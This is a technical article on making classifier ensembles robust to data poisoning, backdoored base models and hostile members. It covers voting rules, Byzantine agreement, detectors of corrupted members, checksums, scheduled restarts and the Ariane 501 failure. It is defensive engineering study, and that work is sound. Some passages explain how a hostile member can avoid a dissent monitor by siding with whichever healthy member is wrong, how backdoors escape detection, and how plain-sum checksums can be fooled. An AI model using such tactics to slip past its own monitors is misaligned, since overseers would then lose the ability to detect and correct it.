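Splitting the data into three parts lowered accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points, and the vote recovered only three of the points that the individual members had lost. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks in larger ensembles to save computation, but this explains little of the loss. A single network slightly narrower than those in the three-part ensemble still reached 50.7% when trained on all the data.

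Splitting the data reduces accuracy less on an easier task. If the right class only has to be among a model's 100 best guesses, using three parts reduces accuracy from 97.0% to 92.7%. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many parts the data can be split into by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of items one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A designer considering three parts can test this estimate by first training one model on a third of the data.

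A better defence may not avoid this drawback. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the best learning method needs n items to classify an input correctly, a dataset of N items can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if its members use the most data-efficient learning method. If the conjecture is true, the main ways to get more protection are to collect more data or to find members that need less of it.

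The problem is worst where data is already scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers data whose items are linked to one another. When an attacker could poison both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and the vote had almost no certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

### Why a shared pretrained model can void the guarantee

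Members that start from a pretrained model need much less data of their own. Levine and Feizi designed a second version of their method for attackers who can change labels but not images. In this version, all the members use features, or learned descriptions of an image, that a network has extracted from the whole collection without using the labels. Each member then learns only from the labels in its own part. With 50 parts, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 70.2% to 90.9% on photographs and from 89.2% to 97.1% on road signs. Jia and colleagues also found that starting from a pretrained model significantly raised certified accuracy.

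The guarantee then depends on the shared features being clean. If an attacker can alter images as well as labels, one altered image is used to train the features that all 50 members share, and could in principle change every vote. A downloaded base model raises the same problem, because the guarantee covers only the data that the designer split up, not a backdoor already in the base model.

The proof fails if images in one part even slightly affect a member trained on another. Levine and Feizi noticed that some code they were building on adjusted the brightness of every image using averages from the entire training set, so each image slightly influenced every member. They considered this a minor error and corrected it by calculating separate averages for each part.

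A designer with only three members can instead give each one a different base model. A backdoor in one base then affects only one member, and all three still benefit from pretraining. But the designer has to confirm that the bases are unrelated. Product descriptions may not reveal whether they are, as with the closely matching models that Kim and colleagues found at two different companies.

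## Which voting rule should be used, and what protects the voter?

Even if a corrupted member has its own data and processor, it still has a vote, and the voting rule determines how much harm that vote can do. The table compares rules for three members, one of them hostile, on a two-class task. The two healthy members err independently, each on 5% of inputs.

| Rule | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|
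| Majority | 9.75% | 0% |
| Weighted hard vote, every weight below one half | 9.75% | 0% |
| Weighted hard vote, hostile member's weight above one half | 100% | 0% |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 9.75% or more | 0% |
| Unanimity | 0.25% | 99.75% |

As shown earlier, the soft vote does worse than the majority vote when the healthy members are only fairly sure of the right class. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so even a healthy member's high probability is weak evidence that it is right.

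Unanimity almost eliminates wrong results, but it lets one hostile member stop the classifier from giving any result at all.

### When two members must agree

The smallest unanimous ensemble has two members. If each errs on 5% of inputs and their errors are independent, there are three possible outcomes with two classes:

- both are right: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%
- both are wrong: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%
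- they disagree, so the voter abstains: 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

The pair gives one twentieth as many wrong results as a single member, but also fewer right ones. If the members share half of their errors, the abstention rate falls to 5% and the share of wrong results rises to 2.5%, so a low abstention rate can be a sign of shared errors.

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested pairs of neural networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. Their simple fully connected networks misclassified about 1.5% of the digits, and their convolutional networks misclassified about 0.4%. Networks of the same kind differed only in how precisely they stored their numbers.

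| Pair | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| One of each kind | 98.31% | 0.17% | 1.52% |
| Two convolutional | 99.46% | 0.24% | 0.30% |

The mixed pair gave the fewest wrong answers, although one of its models was much weaker than the other. The two models still gave the same wrong digit for 17 images, whereas less than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

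Doran and Reif also tried adding the scores of two convolutional networks instead of requiring them to agree. For one pair, this classified all 37 undecided images, 28 correctly and 9 wrongly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida measured abstentions in larger ensembles. The table shows their results for photographs in 100 classes. Their published reliability figures must exclude images without an output, because some totals would otherwise exceed 100%. The table therefore converts these figures to shares of all images.

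| Ensemble | Right | Wrong | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 91.8% | 8.3% | – |
| Three models, two must agree | 89.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Four models, three must agree | 85.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% |

The four-model ensemble halved the share of wrong answers, but it gave no answer for one image in nine. Afrin and Machida also sped up the three-model vote by running the third model only when the first two disagreed. This gave the same results as an ordinary majority vote in 11 milliseconds instead of 19. But the third model then seldom runs, so a fault in it may go unnoticed for longer.

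### When is it safe to abstain?

The right voting rule depends on which mistake is dangerous. Safety engineers distinguish a dangerous failure, in which a protective system doesn't act when it should, from a spurious trip, in which it acts for no reason. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, illustrates a dangerous failure with a safety valve that has jammed open, which has no effect until an emergency, when the valve fails to close. Kenexis notes that redundancy can reduce only one of the two kinds of failure, depending on the voting arrangement.

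The table applies this to a classifier that detects obstacles on the road. Each healthy member misses 5% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 5% of clear roads, and these errors are independent across members.

| Brake if an obstacle is reported by | Missed, all healthy | False alarm, all healthy | Missed, one hostile | False alarm, one hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only member | 5% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
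| Either of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% | 100% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.25% | 100% | 5% |
| Any of three | 0.01% | 14.3% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.25% |

Kenexis's rule holds for pairs of models. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both missed obstacles and false alarms when all the models are healthy, but not when one is compromised. If braking is always safe, the best protection is to brake when any of the three models reports an obstacle, because a compromised model can then hide an obstacle only if both healthy models miss it. However, the compromised model can also keep the car stationary indefinitely by reporting false obstacles.

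Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a single fault that triggered the fallback in a turbine protected by three controllers with a two-out-of-three vote. One controller lost synchronisation with the others over about ten minutes and then disabled its outputs, as designed. This forced every safety channel into its safe state, and the turbine shut down with fire, gas and emergency-button signals all active, although there was no emergency. The article calls this a success because safety came before availability. That is reasonable for a turbine on the ground, but an aircraft engine that stopped for the same reason would be dangerous.

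Cars fall somewhere in between. Gao and colleagues list "failure to produce any output" as a hazard in road-sign recognition, because the car may not respond to an important sign. In the driving experiment described earlier, the simulated car kept its speed when its two detectors disagreed, and it often crashed. Abstaining is safe only if the fallback works without the classifier and the car can stay in the fallback state for as long as a corrupted member keeps triggering it.

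### Weights based on the severity of errors

Some mistakes are worse than others, so Gao and colleagues gave every possible confusion between two road signs a severity score of 0, 1 or 10. For example, misreading a limit of 30 as 80 scores 10. For each model, they multiplied the frequency of each mistake by its severity and added up the results to get a risk score. They then weighted each model's vote in inverse proportion to its risk score. AlexNet received a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0, the safest, 0.573.

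They then tested the ensemble on altered images of German road signs. The table shows the results under the weaker of two iterative attacks, which alter an image in a series of small steps. Severe errors are those that score 10.

| Model or voting rule | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority | 61.7% | 338 |
| Hard vote, severity weights | 60.7% | 62 |
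| Soft vote, equal weights | 61.9% | 66 |
| Soft vote, severity weights | 62.2% | 48 |

Most of the majority vote's severe errors probably came from its default, which was to use the answer from AlexNet, the weakest model, when all three models disagreed. Gao and colleagues also tried a hard vote with weights suggested by a language model, and it made only 63 severe errors, 275 fewer than the majority vote. The suggested weights were 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419, so any two models could outvote the third. If the attack test used the same weights, this was also a majority vote, but with EfficientNetB0 as the default. Changing the default would then account for the entire reduction, and abstaining when all three models disagreed would have avoided at least as many severe errors.

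The comparison with EfficientNetB0 alone is also doubtful. Gao and colleagues don't say which model the attacked images were built to fool, but the results of the hard vote with severity weights offer a clue. EfficientNetB0 has a weight of 0.573 and so decides every result, which means the vote should always score the same as that model. On unaltered images, the two had identical accuracy and error counts for both the German signs and a set of Arabic ones. (VGG16 was slightly more accurate on the Arabic signs, so the vote didn't simply match the most accurate model.) Under attack, however, the vote made 62 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 118.

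The two tests therefore probably used different attacked images. Perhaps each single model was tested on images built to fool it, while the ensemble was tested on images built to fool only one of its members. If so, 62 is the fairer figure for EfficientNetB0, and the best voting rule avoided 14 severe errors, not 70. An attack designed to fool all three members at once would be a harder test.

The severity weights still seem to help. In soft votes, they reduced severe errors from 66 to 48 on the German signs and from 38 to 15 on the Arabic ones. They hardly changed accuracy, and the ensemble still misread more than a third of the attacked German signs. The severity scores also depend on judgement. Gao and colleagues consider it harmless to misread a stop sign as a general danger warning, but others might disagree.

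### Why no member should have more than half the weight

Weights can have only two effects in a three-member hard vote. If every weight is below half the total, any two members that agree outvote the third, as in a majority vote, and the weights matter only when all three disagree. If one weight is above half the total, that member decides every result, so the ensemble again has a single point of failure despite having three members.

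A designer can accidentally give one member more than half the voting weight. Under the formula that Gao and colleagues use, this happens when two members have equal risk scores and the third member's score is less than half as high. The third member gets this weight because it did well in tests, but it could be corrupted after those tests.

Soft votes have the same limit. By the margin bound given earlier, a member with weight w can move the margin between two classes by up to 2w. The margin can't exceed 1, so a member with more than half the weight can overrule the others even when they are certain. Extra weight helps a hostile member even below that threshold. In a two-class vote with three members, the two healthy ones must give the correct class an average probability above 75% to outvote the hostile one if the weights are equal, and above about 86% if the hostile member has a weight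 of 0.419.

### Keeping the voter simple and separate

A corrupted voter is worse than a hostile member because it can output any result, even when every member is correct. In 2012 Ulbrich, Hoffmann and colleagues warned that triple redundancy leaves single points of failure, such as the voter, unprotected. Ayrault, Hardin and Pessaux call the voter highly safety-critical because it is often the last barrier that can keep a failure from taking effect.

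A more accurate ensemble needs a more reliable voter. If a faulty voter turns 0.1% of right results into wrong ones, the error rate of an ensemble with three healthy members rises from about 0.7% to 0.8%, but with five healthy members it nearly doubles, from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

A hard vote is simple enough to test completely. With 43 kinds of road sign, each member can send 43 different votes or none, so three members can send 44³ = 85,184 combinations, and a computer can check the voter's output for each. A soft vote takes in 129 probabilities, 43 from each member, which have far too many combinations to test. A weighted vote also depends on stored weights that a memory fault could change.

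Voters that have to remember past faults are more complicated. In *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (2025), AP, Babu and John describe one they designed for the redundant inputs of a control system. They formally verified it, meaning they proved mathematically that the design meets its stated requirements. The voter uses the history of several cycles to distinguish temporary faults from permanent ones. If it cannot identify the sound inputs, it may repeat its previous output for a short time to give them time to recover.

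Much of the work in verifying a voting system goes into stating the requirements unambiguously. A proof can't show that the requirements themselves are right, so a verified voter might still reject the one sensor that was correct. Repeating the last output may be sensible for a measurement that changes slowly, but a car that did this with speed limits could drive past a school at the previous road's limit.

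The voter also needs protection from the members, because an attacker who takes over a computer they share can alter the voter too. If the voter runs on a separate processor that accepts only votes, a corrupted member can influence it only by casting wrong votes.

### What does it cost to replicate the voter?

Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated how much equipment their design with triplicated voters would need. In their example, the voting circuits attached to each module were 99.9% reliable. Dividing a computer into 67 triplicated modules gave 95% reliability and required 3.2 times as much equipment as the original. The highest possible reliability, 98.8%, required about 1,000 modules and six times the equipment, half of it voting circuits. Dividing the computer further would have reduced reliability because the voters would have failed too often.

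The Saturn V rocket's computer stayed well below that number. NASA describes a design with seven modules, each with ten voted outputs on average.

An ensemble of classifiers votes only once, so two extra voters add almost no computation compared with running three neural networks. But three voters produce three results, and something has to act on them. If a single speed controller chooses among them, that controller becomes the new single point of failure. The voters may also disagree, even if all are working.

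### Why agreement without a trusted voter takes 3f + 1 members

Suppose a car has three computers, each running one member and one voter, and the computers send one another their votes. The first member correctly reads a speed-limit sign as 20, and the second misreads it as 70. The third is corrupted and reports 20 to the first computer and 70 to the second. The first voter counts two votes for 20, while the second counts two for 70. Both voters work correctly, but they give the car different speed limits.

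*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses this kind of fault. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of the group, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. In the car, the commander corresponds to an ensemble member reporting its vote, and the lieutenants correspond to the computers that receive it.

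Three generals can't solve this if one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the second says he received "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the first lieutenant would see the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had given them different orders, so he must attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, which breaks the first condition.

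The same argument rules out 3f generals with f traitors, because each of three generals could simulate f of them. So at least 3f + 1 generals are needed, and Lamport and colleagues give a method that works with that number. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant passes on the order he received from the commander to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

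The problem is easier if nobody can forge or alter a signed message. Three generals are then enough, because two different orders with the commander's signature expose the commander. A trusted voter avoids the problem, since each member then sends its vote to only one place.

### Does Byzantine agreement make a classifier safe?

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running at least 3f + 1 AI models in parallel and having them agree on each output through a protocol of this kind. They report no experiments. They argue that agreement on a correct outcome is assured as long as most of the models are correct.

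The proposal is a sound way to get the same result to every part of a system, but the protocol doesn't make that result right. Lamport and colleagues, like Schneider, assume that all working processors give the same output, but healthy classifiers often disagree. They also remark that a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". But when classifiers are divided over a speed-limit sign, one of the two decisions is wrong.

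An ensemble of four members, one of them hostile, could return a result only if three agree. If there are two classes and each healthy member errs independently on 5% of inputs, the ensemble is right 85.7% of the time, wrong 0.7% and undecided 13.5%. A three-member majority vote is wrong 9.75% of the time. But the improvement comes from the extra member and the stricter threshold, and a trusted voter applying the same rule would achieve it without the protocol.

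He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, examine what happens when members follow the protocol and still approve something wrong. Besides the number of hostile members, f, they set a limit e on how many other members may support the same wrong result, and a limit u on how many may fail to support the right one. A wrong result can then get up to f + e votes, and the right one gets at least n − f − u, where n is the number of members. For a trusted voter to tell them apart, n must be at least 2f + e + u + 1. In a two-class vote, a mistake by one healthy member counts towards both e and u, so allowing for one such mistake raises the minimum to 2f + 3. With one hostile member, the minimum is five members, as in the earlier calculation, and five are also enough for the method of Lamport and colleagues.

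Both limits can fail if the members share a weakness. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that Byzantine guarantees don't require failures to be independent and hold even if the f faulty members conspire. But they do require that no more than f members are faulty, and they don't cover sound members that all rely on the same bad evidence. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that one design flaw affecting more than f models would void the guarantee.

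They also acknowledge that tolerating one faulty model takes four times the computing, that the extra rounds of messages take time, and that the voting software may contain bugs of its own. One of their examples shows that the voting threshold matters more than the protocol. Four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. If braking is safe, a rule that lets one module stop the car would be better. For three classifiers in one car, a small verified voter is the simpler choice. Byzantine agreement is more useful in another of their examples, in which several cars at a junction must decide who goes first without a computer they all trust.

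Whichever voting method a designer chooses, ordinary fixed code should run it, because counting votes doesn't require a language model, and groups of language models can fail to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of small language models try to agree on a number by exchanging proposals. The task gave the models no reason to prefer any number. With no hostile member, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The larger of the two models succeeded 75.4% of the time, but only 59.1% when its instructions mentioned that hostile members might be present. Hostile members, when added, mostly prevented agreement and seldom led the group to a false one. Stronger models may do better.

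## Can a corrupted member be found and replaced?

A three-member ensemble can outvote one corrupted member, but it can't reliably withstand a second. In the driving experiment described earlier, Wen and colleagues saw no collisions with one damaged detector out of three, but frequent collisions with two. Machida (2025), a co-author of that study, concluded in a talk that such systems need a way to recover.

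Suppose that members are corrupted independently and at a constant rate, each after a year on average. With three healthy members, the first corruption comes after four months on average. Two healthy members remain, so the second comes six months later on average. The ensemble therefore loses its healthy majority after ten months on average, sooner than the twelve months a single model would last. An ensemble of five would lose its majority even sooner, after a little over nine months.

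The ensemble's advantage comes early. After one month, a single model has an 8% chance of being corrupted, while a three-member ensemble has only a 1.8% chance of having a corrupted majority. Masking delays the ensemble's failure, but the delay is useful only if somebody finds and replaces the corrupted member before another one fails.

### What does dissent reveal?

A single dissenting vote is weak evidence that a member is corrupted, but the voter can count how often each member is outvoted. If a two-class ensemble has three healthy members that each misclassify 6% of inputs, with independent errors, each member is outvoted on about one input in 18.

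Counting mistakes soon reveals a member with a higher error rate. If a healthy member errs on 6% of inputs and a corrupted one on 24%, they make about six and 24 mistakes, respectively, over 100 inputs. Flagging any member with 14 or more mistakes would flag the healthy one about 0.3% of the time and miss the corrupted one about 0.5% of the time. With 200 inputs and a suitable threshold, both the false-flag and miss rates fall below 0.1%.

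That calculation uses the correct answers, which aren't available to the voter. The voter has to count each member's dissents instead, but the gap between the healthy and corrupted members is nearly as wide. In an ensemble of two healthy members and one corrupted member, each healthy member dissents on 5.6% of inputs and the corrupted one on 21.5%.

Shared errors make dissent less reliable as evidence of corruption. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, analysed the related problem of choosing among trained models without labels. Disagreement counts a model's private errors in full but subtracts the errors it shares with the consensus, so a model that conforms to a biased majority gets a better score. In an ensemble, if two members make the same mistake and the third reads the sign correctly, the third dissents. A healthy member that is weak in poor light will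 also dissent more every evening, so the voter needs a baseline for that member at that time of day.

A backdoor can escape this kind of detection. If the trigger appears on one input in 10,000, a batch of 100 inputs has a 99% chance of not containing it. Over 10,000 inputs, the backdoor adds about one dissent to the 560 or so that the member would cast anyway, and that number varies by about 23 by chance. The extra dissents would stand out clearly only after around 50 million inputs, and an attacker may need the trigger to work only once.

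A hostile member that can see or predict the other votes can avoid ever dissenting. When the two healthy members agree, it votes with them, since it couldn't change the result. When they disagree, it sides with the one that is wrong, which makes the one that is right the dissenter. With healthy error rates of 6%, the vote is wrong on 11.6% of inputs, the same as with a member that always votes for the wrong class. Each healthy member dissents on 5.6% of inputs and the hostile member never does, so a voter that removed the most frequent dissenter would remove a healthy member.

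Test inputs with known answers can expose such a member, because it would be wrong on 11.6% of them. This works only if the member can't distinguish the test inputs from real ones.

### A detector for batches of votes

In *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, Shicht and Cassuto (2025) developed three ways to find a faulty member from its votes. In their model, several classifiers in different places sort the same inputs into two classes and send their answers to a central voter. One unknown member is faulty, and each of its answers arrives reversed with probability ε. The voter examines a batch of N inputs at once because a single input gives too little information.

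The first detector is blind, meaning that it uses no prior information about the members. For each member, it counts the inputs on which that member differs from the majority of the others, then flags the member with the highest count.

The second detector knows how often each pair of members normally agrees. For each member i, it calculates

average over the other members j of (p − a) / (2p − 1)

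where p is the normal agreement rate of members i and j, and a is their agreement rate in this batch. Suppose that two members normally agree on 90% of inputs, and that one of them now has 20% of its answers reversed. They will agree on only 74%, and the formula turns that shortfall of 16 points into 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, the share of reversed answers. All of the faulty member's pairs show this shortfall, so its average is about ε. A healthy member has only one such pair, so in an ensemble of M members its average is about ε/(M − 1), or 0.067 with four members.

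For each member, the third detector measures how much worse the member's normal rates fit the batch than the best-fitting rates do. It flags the member with the largest gap, but only if that gap exceeds a threshold. The other two detectors always flag a member, even when none is corrupted.

Shicht and Cassuto calculated the blind detector's chance of success for members that are right 70% of the time and batches of 200 inputs. When ε is zero, the detector does no better than guessing among the members. Its chance of success rises with ε, and at higher values of ε it is greater in ensembles of ten than in ensembles of four.

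They then trained four neural networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, reversed some of one network's answers, and blocked whichever network the blind detector flagged. When ε was large enough, accuracy came close to that of a system that always blocked the corrupted network. Without detection, accuracy fell in proportion to ε.

Using four members makes wrongly flagging a healthy one look less harmful than it would be in a larger ensemble. With four members, the voter breaks ties by a coin toss, and four independent, equally accurate members voting this way are exactly as accurate as three. Blocking a healthy member at random therefore has almost no effect on accuracy. In an ensemble of five with q = 0.05, it would raise the error rate from about 0.1% to 0.7%. Shicht and Cassuto also report how often the third detector misses a faulty member but not how often it flags a healthy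 one, and a lower threshold reduces misses but increases false flags.

The method suits a member that fails often and at random. A backdoor that triggers on one in 10,000 inputs corresponds to an ε of about 0.0001, where the blind detector does little better than chance. A car also can't wait for 200 signs before it acts on the first, so it would have to use the result for later signs.

### Checking the weights instead of the votes

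Damage to a member's memory can be found without looking at its votes. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks with the same design but different weights, and averages their outputs. It also stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. If a weight is 0.3 in the first network and 0.5 in the second, the stored sum is 0.8.

Before using a layer, the system checks that each pair of corresponding weights in the two networks still adds up to its stored sum. If a pair doesn't, the system totals all the weights in that layer for each network and compares the totals with recorded checksums to find which network has changed. It can then recover the lost weight by subtracting the undamaged network's weight from the stored sum. For example, if the sum is 0.8 and the undamaged weight is 0.5, the lost weight is 0.3. Meanwhile, the undamaged network keeps classifying.

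NAPER needs about as much memory as three copies of one network. In tests on a small computer of the kind used in cameras and robots, it ran about 40% faster than conventional triple redundancy and was 4.2% more accurate. Part of the gain comes from averaging two different networks, which isn't possible with three identical copies. An older ensemble with no repair mechanism lost accuracy as flipped bits accumulated.

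Checksums also have an advantage over counting dissents because they can reveal a change to the weights even if it affects only one input in a million, as long as the change was made after the checksums were recorded. But the checksums need protection too. Rajagede and colleagues suggest keeping them in a secure area of memory or refreshing them regularly, but refreshing them from altered weights would let those weights pass the check.

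A plain sum is also a weak defence against a deliberate attacker, who could raise one weight and lower another by the same amount without changing the checksum. NAPER would then treat the stored sums as faulty and recalculate them from the altered weights. A cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge, would prevent this. Checks of this kind cannot detect a backdoor that was in the weights from the start.

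### Restarting members on a schedule

Blocking a suspect member is a drastic step in a three-member ensemble, because the ensemble must then abstain whenever the remaining two disagree. Restarting that member from a clean copy may take only half a second, so doing it by mistake does little harm. A designer can therefore restart a member on weak evidence, or restart every member regularly without any evidence.

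*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov) describes the first system to proactively recover replicas that might be hostile. The system tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within a short period called the window of vulnerability. In a classifier ensemble with a trusted voter, the equivalent aim is to keep corrupted members in the minority at all times.

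In the example where members last a year on average before being corrupted, daily restarts would leave each member corrupted for about half a day per year, and two would be corrupted at once for only a few minutes per year. This assumes that members become corrupted independently and that a restart removes the corruption.

In a 2025 paper, *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues calculated the benefit for road signs. They trained three networks on the German benchmark, then damaged each one by replacing a weight in its first layer with a random number between −10 and 30. They chose the damage so that all three had similar accuracy afterward.

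| Network | Accuracy when healthy | Accuracy when damaged |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.0% | 75.5% |
| ResNet50 | 92.1% | 77.2% |
| LeNet | 93.0% | 75.1% |

The error rates averaged 6.3% and 24.0%. The error overlap averaged 0.37, measured here as the number of images that both networks in a pair got wrong, divided by the number that the less accurate one got wrong.

Wen and colleagues then modelled how members change over time. A healthy member first becomes compromised, meaning it still answers but makes more mistakes, and later stops working. Each step takes 1,523 seconds (about 25 minutes) on average. They took this figure from earlier work and describe it as hard to estimate. The system detects a stopped member and restarts it in half a second, but it doesn't detect a compromised one. If periodic restarts are used, the system also restarts one randomly chosen member every 300 seconds,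 healthy or not.

The table shows the published reliability, defined as the share of inputs on which the system doesn't give a wrong output.

| Members | Only stopped members restarted | Periodic restarts added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

The pair ranks first because its voter skips the decision when the two members disagree, and a skipped decision doesn't count as an error. By the paper's formulas, two healthy members give a wrong output on 2.3% of images, no output on 7.9%, and a correct output on 89.7%, compared with 93.7% correct for one healthy member. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the result, as with any form of abstention, doesn't hold where skipping is unsafe.

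Restarting members at random is also slower than restarting them in a fixed order. A compromised member waits about 750 seconds on average to be restarted, with no upper limit. With a fixed order, the average wait would be 450 seconds and the longest 900.

### An error in the formula for three members

The three-member results contain a mistake. Equation 1 of the paper gives the probability that a vote among three equally accurate members is wrong:

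3αp(1 − α) + α²p

Here p is the error rate of one member and α is the overlap. This is the earlier formula for three healthy members with overlapping errors, with the added assumption that all three are wrong together on a share α²p of inputs. But when the paper applies it to the road-sign ensemble, the formula becomes

[3αp(1 − α) + α²] × p

The first term now contains p twice. Since p is well below 1, this makes errors look much rarer than they should. The mistake affects only the two states in which all three members have the same error rate.

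| State of the three members | Published reliability | Recomputed with equation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three healthy | 0.989 | 0.947 |
| Two healthy, one compromised | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| One healthy, two compromised | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Three compromised | 0.927 | 0.799 |

In the published column, an ensemble with three compromised members ranks as more reliable than one with two healthy members and one compromised member, which makes no sense. In the recomputed column, reliability falls with each additional compromised member.

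Without periodic restarts, the modelled system spends about a quarter of its time in each of these states. The published values average 0.903, and the recomputed ones average 0.861. With periodic restarts, the corrected figure is roughly 0.92 instead of 0.953.

Periodic restarts therefore still make a three-member ensemble more reliable, and the figures for one and two members don't change. Two members are still the most reliable, now by a wider margin. But with periodic restarts, three members are now about as reliable as one, at 0.920, so the calculation no longer shows much benefit from the two extra networks.

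The mistake also explains why Wen and colleagues found that three members without periodic restarts became less reliable as the average time to compromise rose from 100 to 1,000 seconds, although slower attacks should do less harm. With fast attacks, all three members are compromised most of the time, and the faulty formula gives that state a high score. With equation 1, reliability rises steadily as attacks become slower.

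Even the corrected figures are uncertain, because the overlap between pairs doesn't determine how often all three members are wrong together. Depending on how often that happens, the reliability of three healthy members could be anywhere from 0.930 to 0.977. Counting the three networks' votes on the test images would give the true value.

### Restarts in a simulated car

The driving tests in the same paper don't use the faulty formula. Wen and colleagues used the same three detectors as in the earlier driving experiment. They drove the simulated car along eight routes, five times each with periodic restarts and five times without. Each run lasted about 30 seconds, so they sped up the damage. A detector became compromised after eight seconds on average and stopped working after another 16. In the runs with periodic restarts, the system restarted one detector every three seconds.

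The car had no collisions in 40 runs with periodic restarts, but collided in 33 of 40 runs without them. The difference is far too large to be chance. But 40 runs is a small sample, so the true chance of a collision with restarts could be as high as about 7% per run.

Less frequent restarts gave less protection, though the numbers are small. On one route, none of five runs had a collision when restarts came every three seconds. The number of runs with a collision rose to one at five seconds, two at seven, three at nine, and four without periodic restarts.

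The test also gave the restart mechanism information that a real car would lack. The mechanism favoured compromised detectors with a probability of two thirds, although periodic restarts are meant to work without knowledge of which detectors are compromised. If one of three detectors is compromised, a random choice finds it only a third of the time. If the choice had been purely random, the simulated car might have needed more frequent restarts to do as well.

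### What can't a restart remove?

A restart replaces the weights in working memory with a stored copy, so it can only remove corruption that the copy doesn't contain.

| Source of the corruption | Member after a restart | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in working memory | Healthy | The restart |
| Attacker who has broken into the running program | Healthy until the next break-in | Fixing the weakness that let the attacker in |
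| Permanently faulty memory chip | Probably corrupted again | Different hardware |
| Altered stored copy | Corrupted | An unaltered copy from elsewhere |
| Backdoor learned in training | Corrupted | A different model |

If someone alters the stored copy while a healthy version is running, the next restart installs the altered one. If all three members load their weights from the same store, an attacker who controls it can corrupt the whole ensemble. With one restart every 300 seconds in a fixed order, this would take at most 15 minutes. Separate, read-only copies reduce the risk, as does checking a cryptographic hash before each restart.

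The restart mechanism is as critical as the voter, because it can overwrite every member. Wen and colleagues assume neither can fail or be attacked. They argue both are simple enough to run in formally verified software or directly in hardware.

One suggested defence against attackers who break in repeatedly is to load a different model or software framework at each restart, so that the same attack may not work again. This helps less against a backdoor. If a car rotates evenly through five models, three at a time, and one has a backdoor, that model is in use 60% of the time. The other two models running with it can still outvote it, but someone has to identify it before it can be removed for good.

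## What does safety engineering demand of redundant channels?

Replacing a bad ensemble member helps only if the others haven't failed for the same reason. Engineers of rockets, aircraft and nuclear plants have worked on this problem for decades. They call each redundant path that performs the same safety function a channel, and they learned some of their hardest lessons from accidents in which every channel was installed but the redundancy didn't help.

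### Ariane 501: two copies of one mistake

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. The two had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the back-up if the active one failed. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), found that the back-up failed first and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

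Both units ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with an upper limit. On Ariane 4 the number had always stayed below the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation that failed wasn't useful on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it so that the two rockets could share software.

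A third identical unit and a voter would have made no difference, because the third unit would have failed too. Each unit made matters worse by shutting down its processor when it detected the error. The designers had chosen this response because they assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults, which a back-up can handle. Lions points out that the hardware in both units was healthy. Stopping output is the mildest way for one member to fail, but here both channels stopped at once and the rocket had no safe fallback. The board recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimates.

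The main computer should also have rejected the diagnostic information that the failed active unit sent. Instead, it treated the information as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. A voter in an ensemble likewise needs to check that each message it receives is a valid vote.

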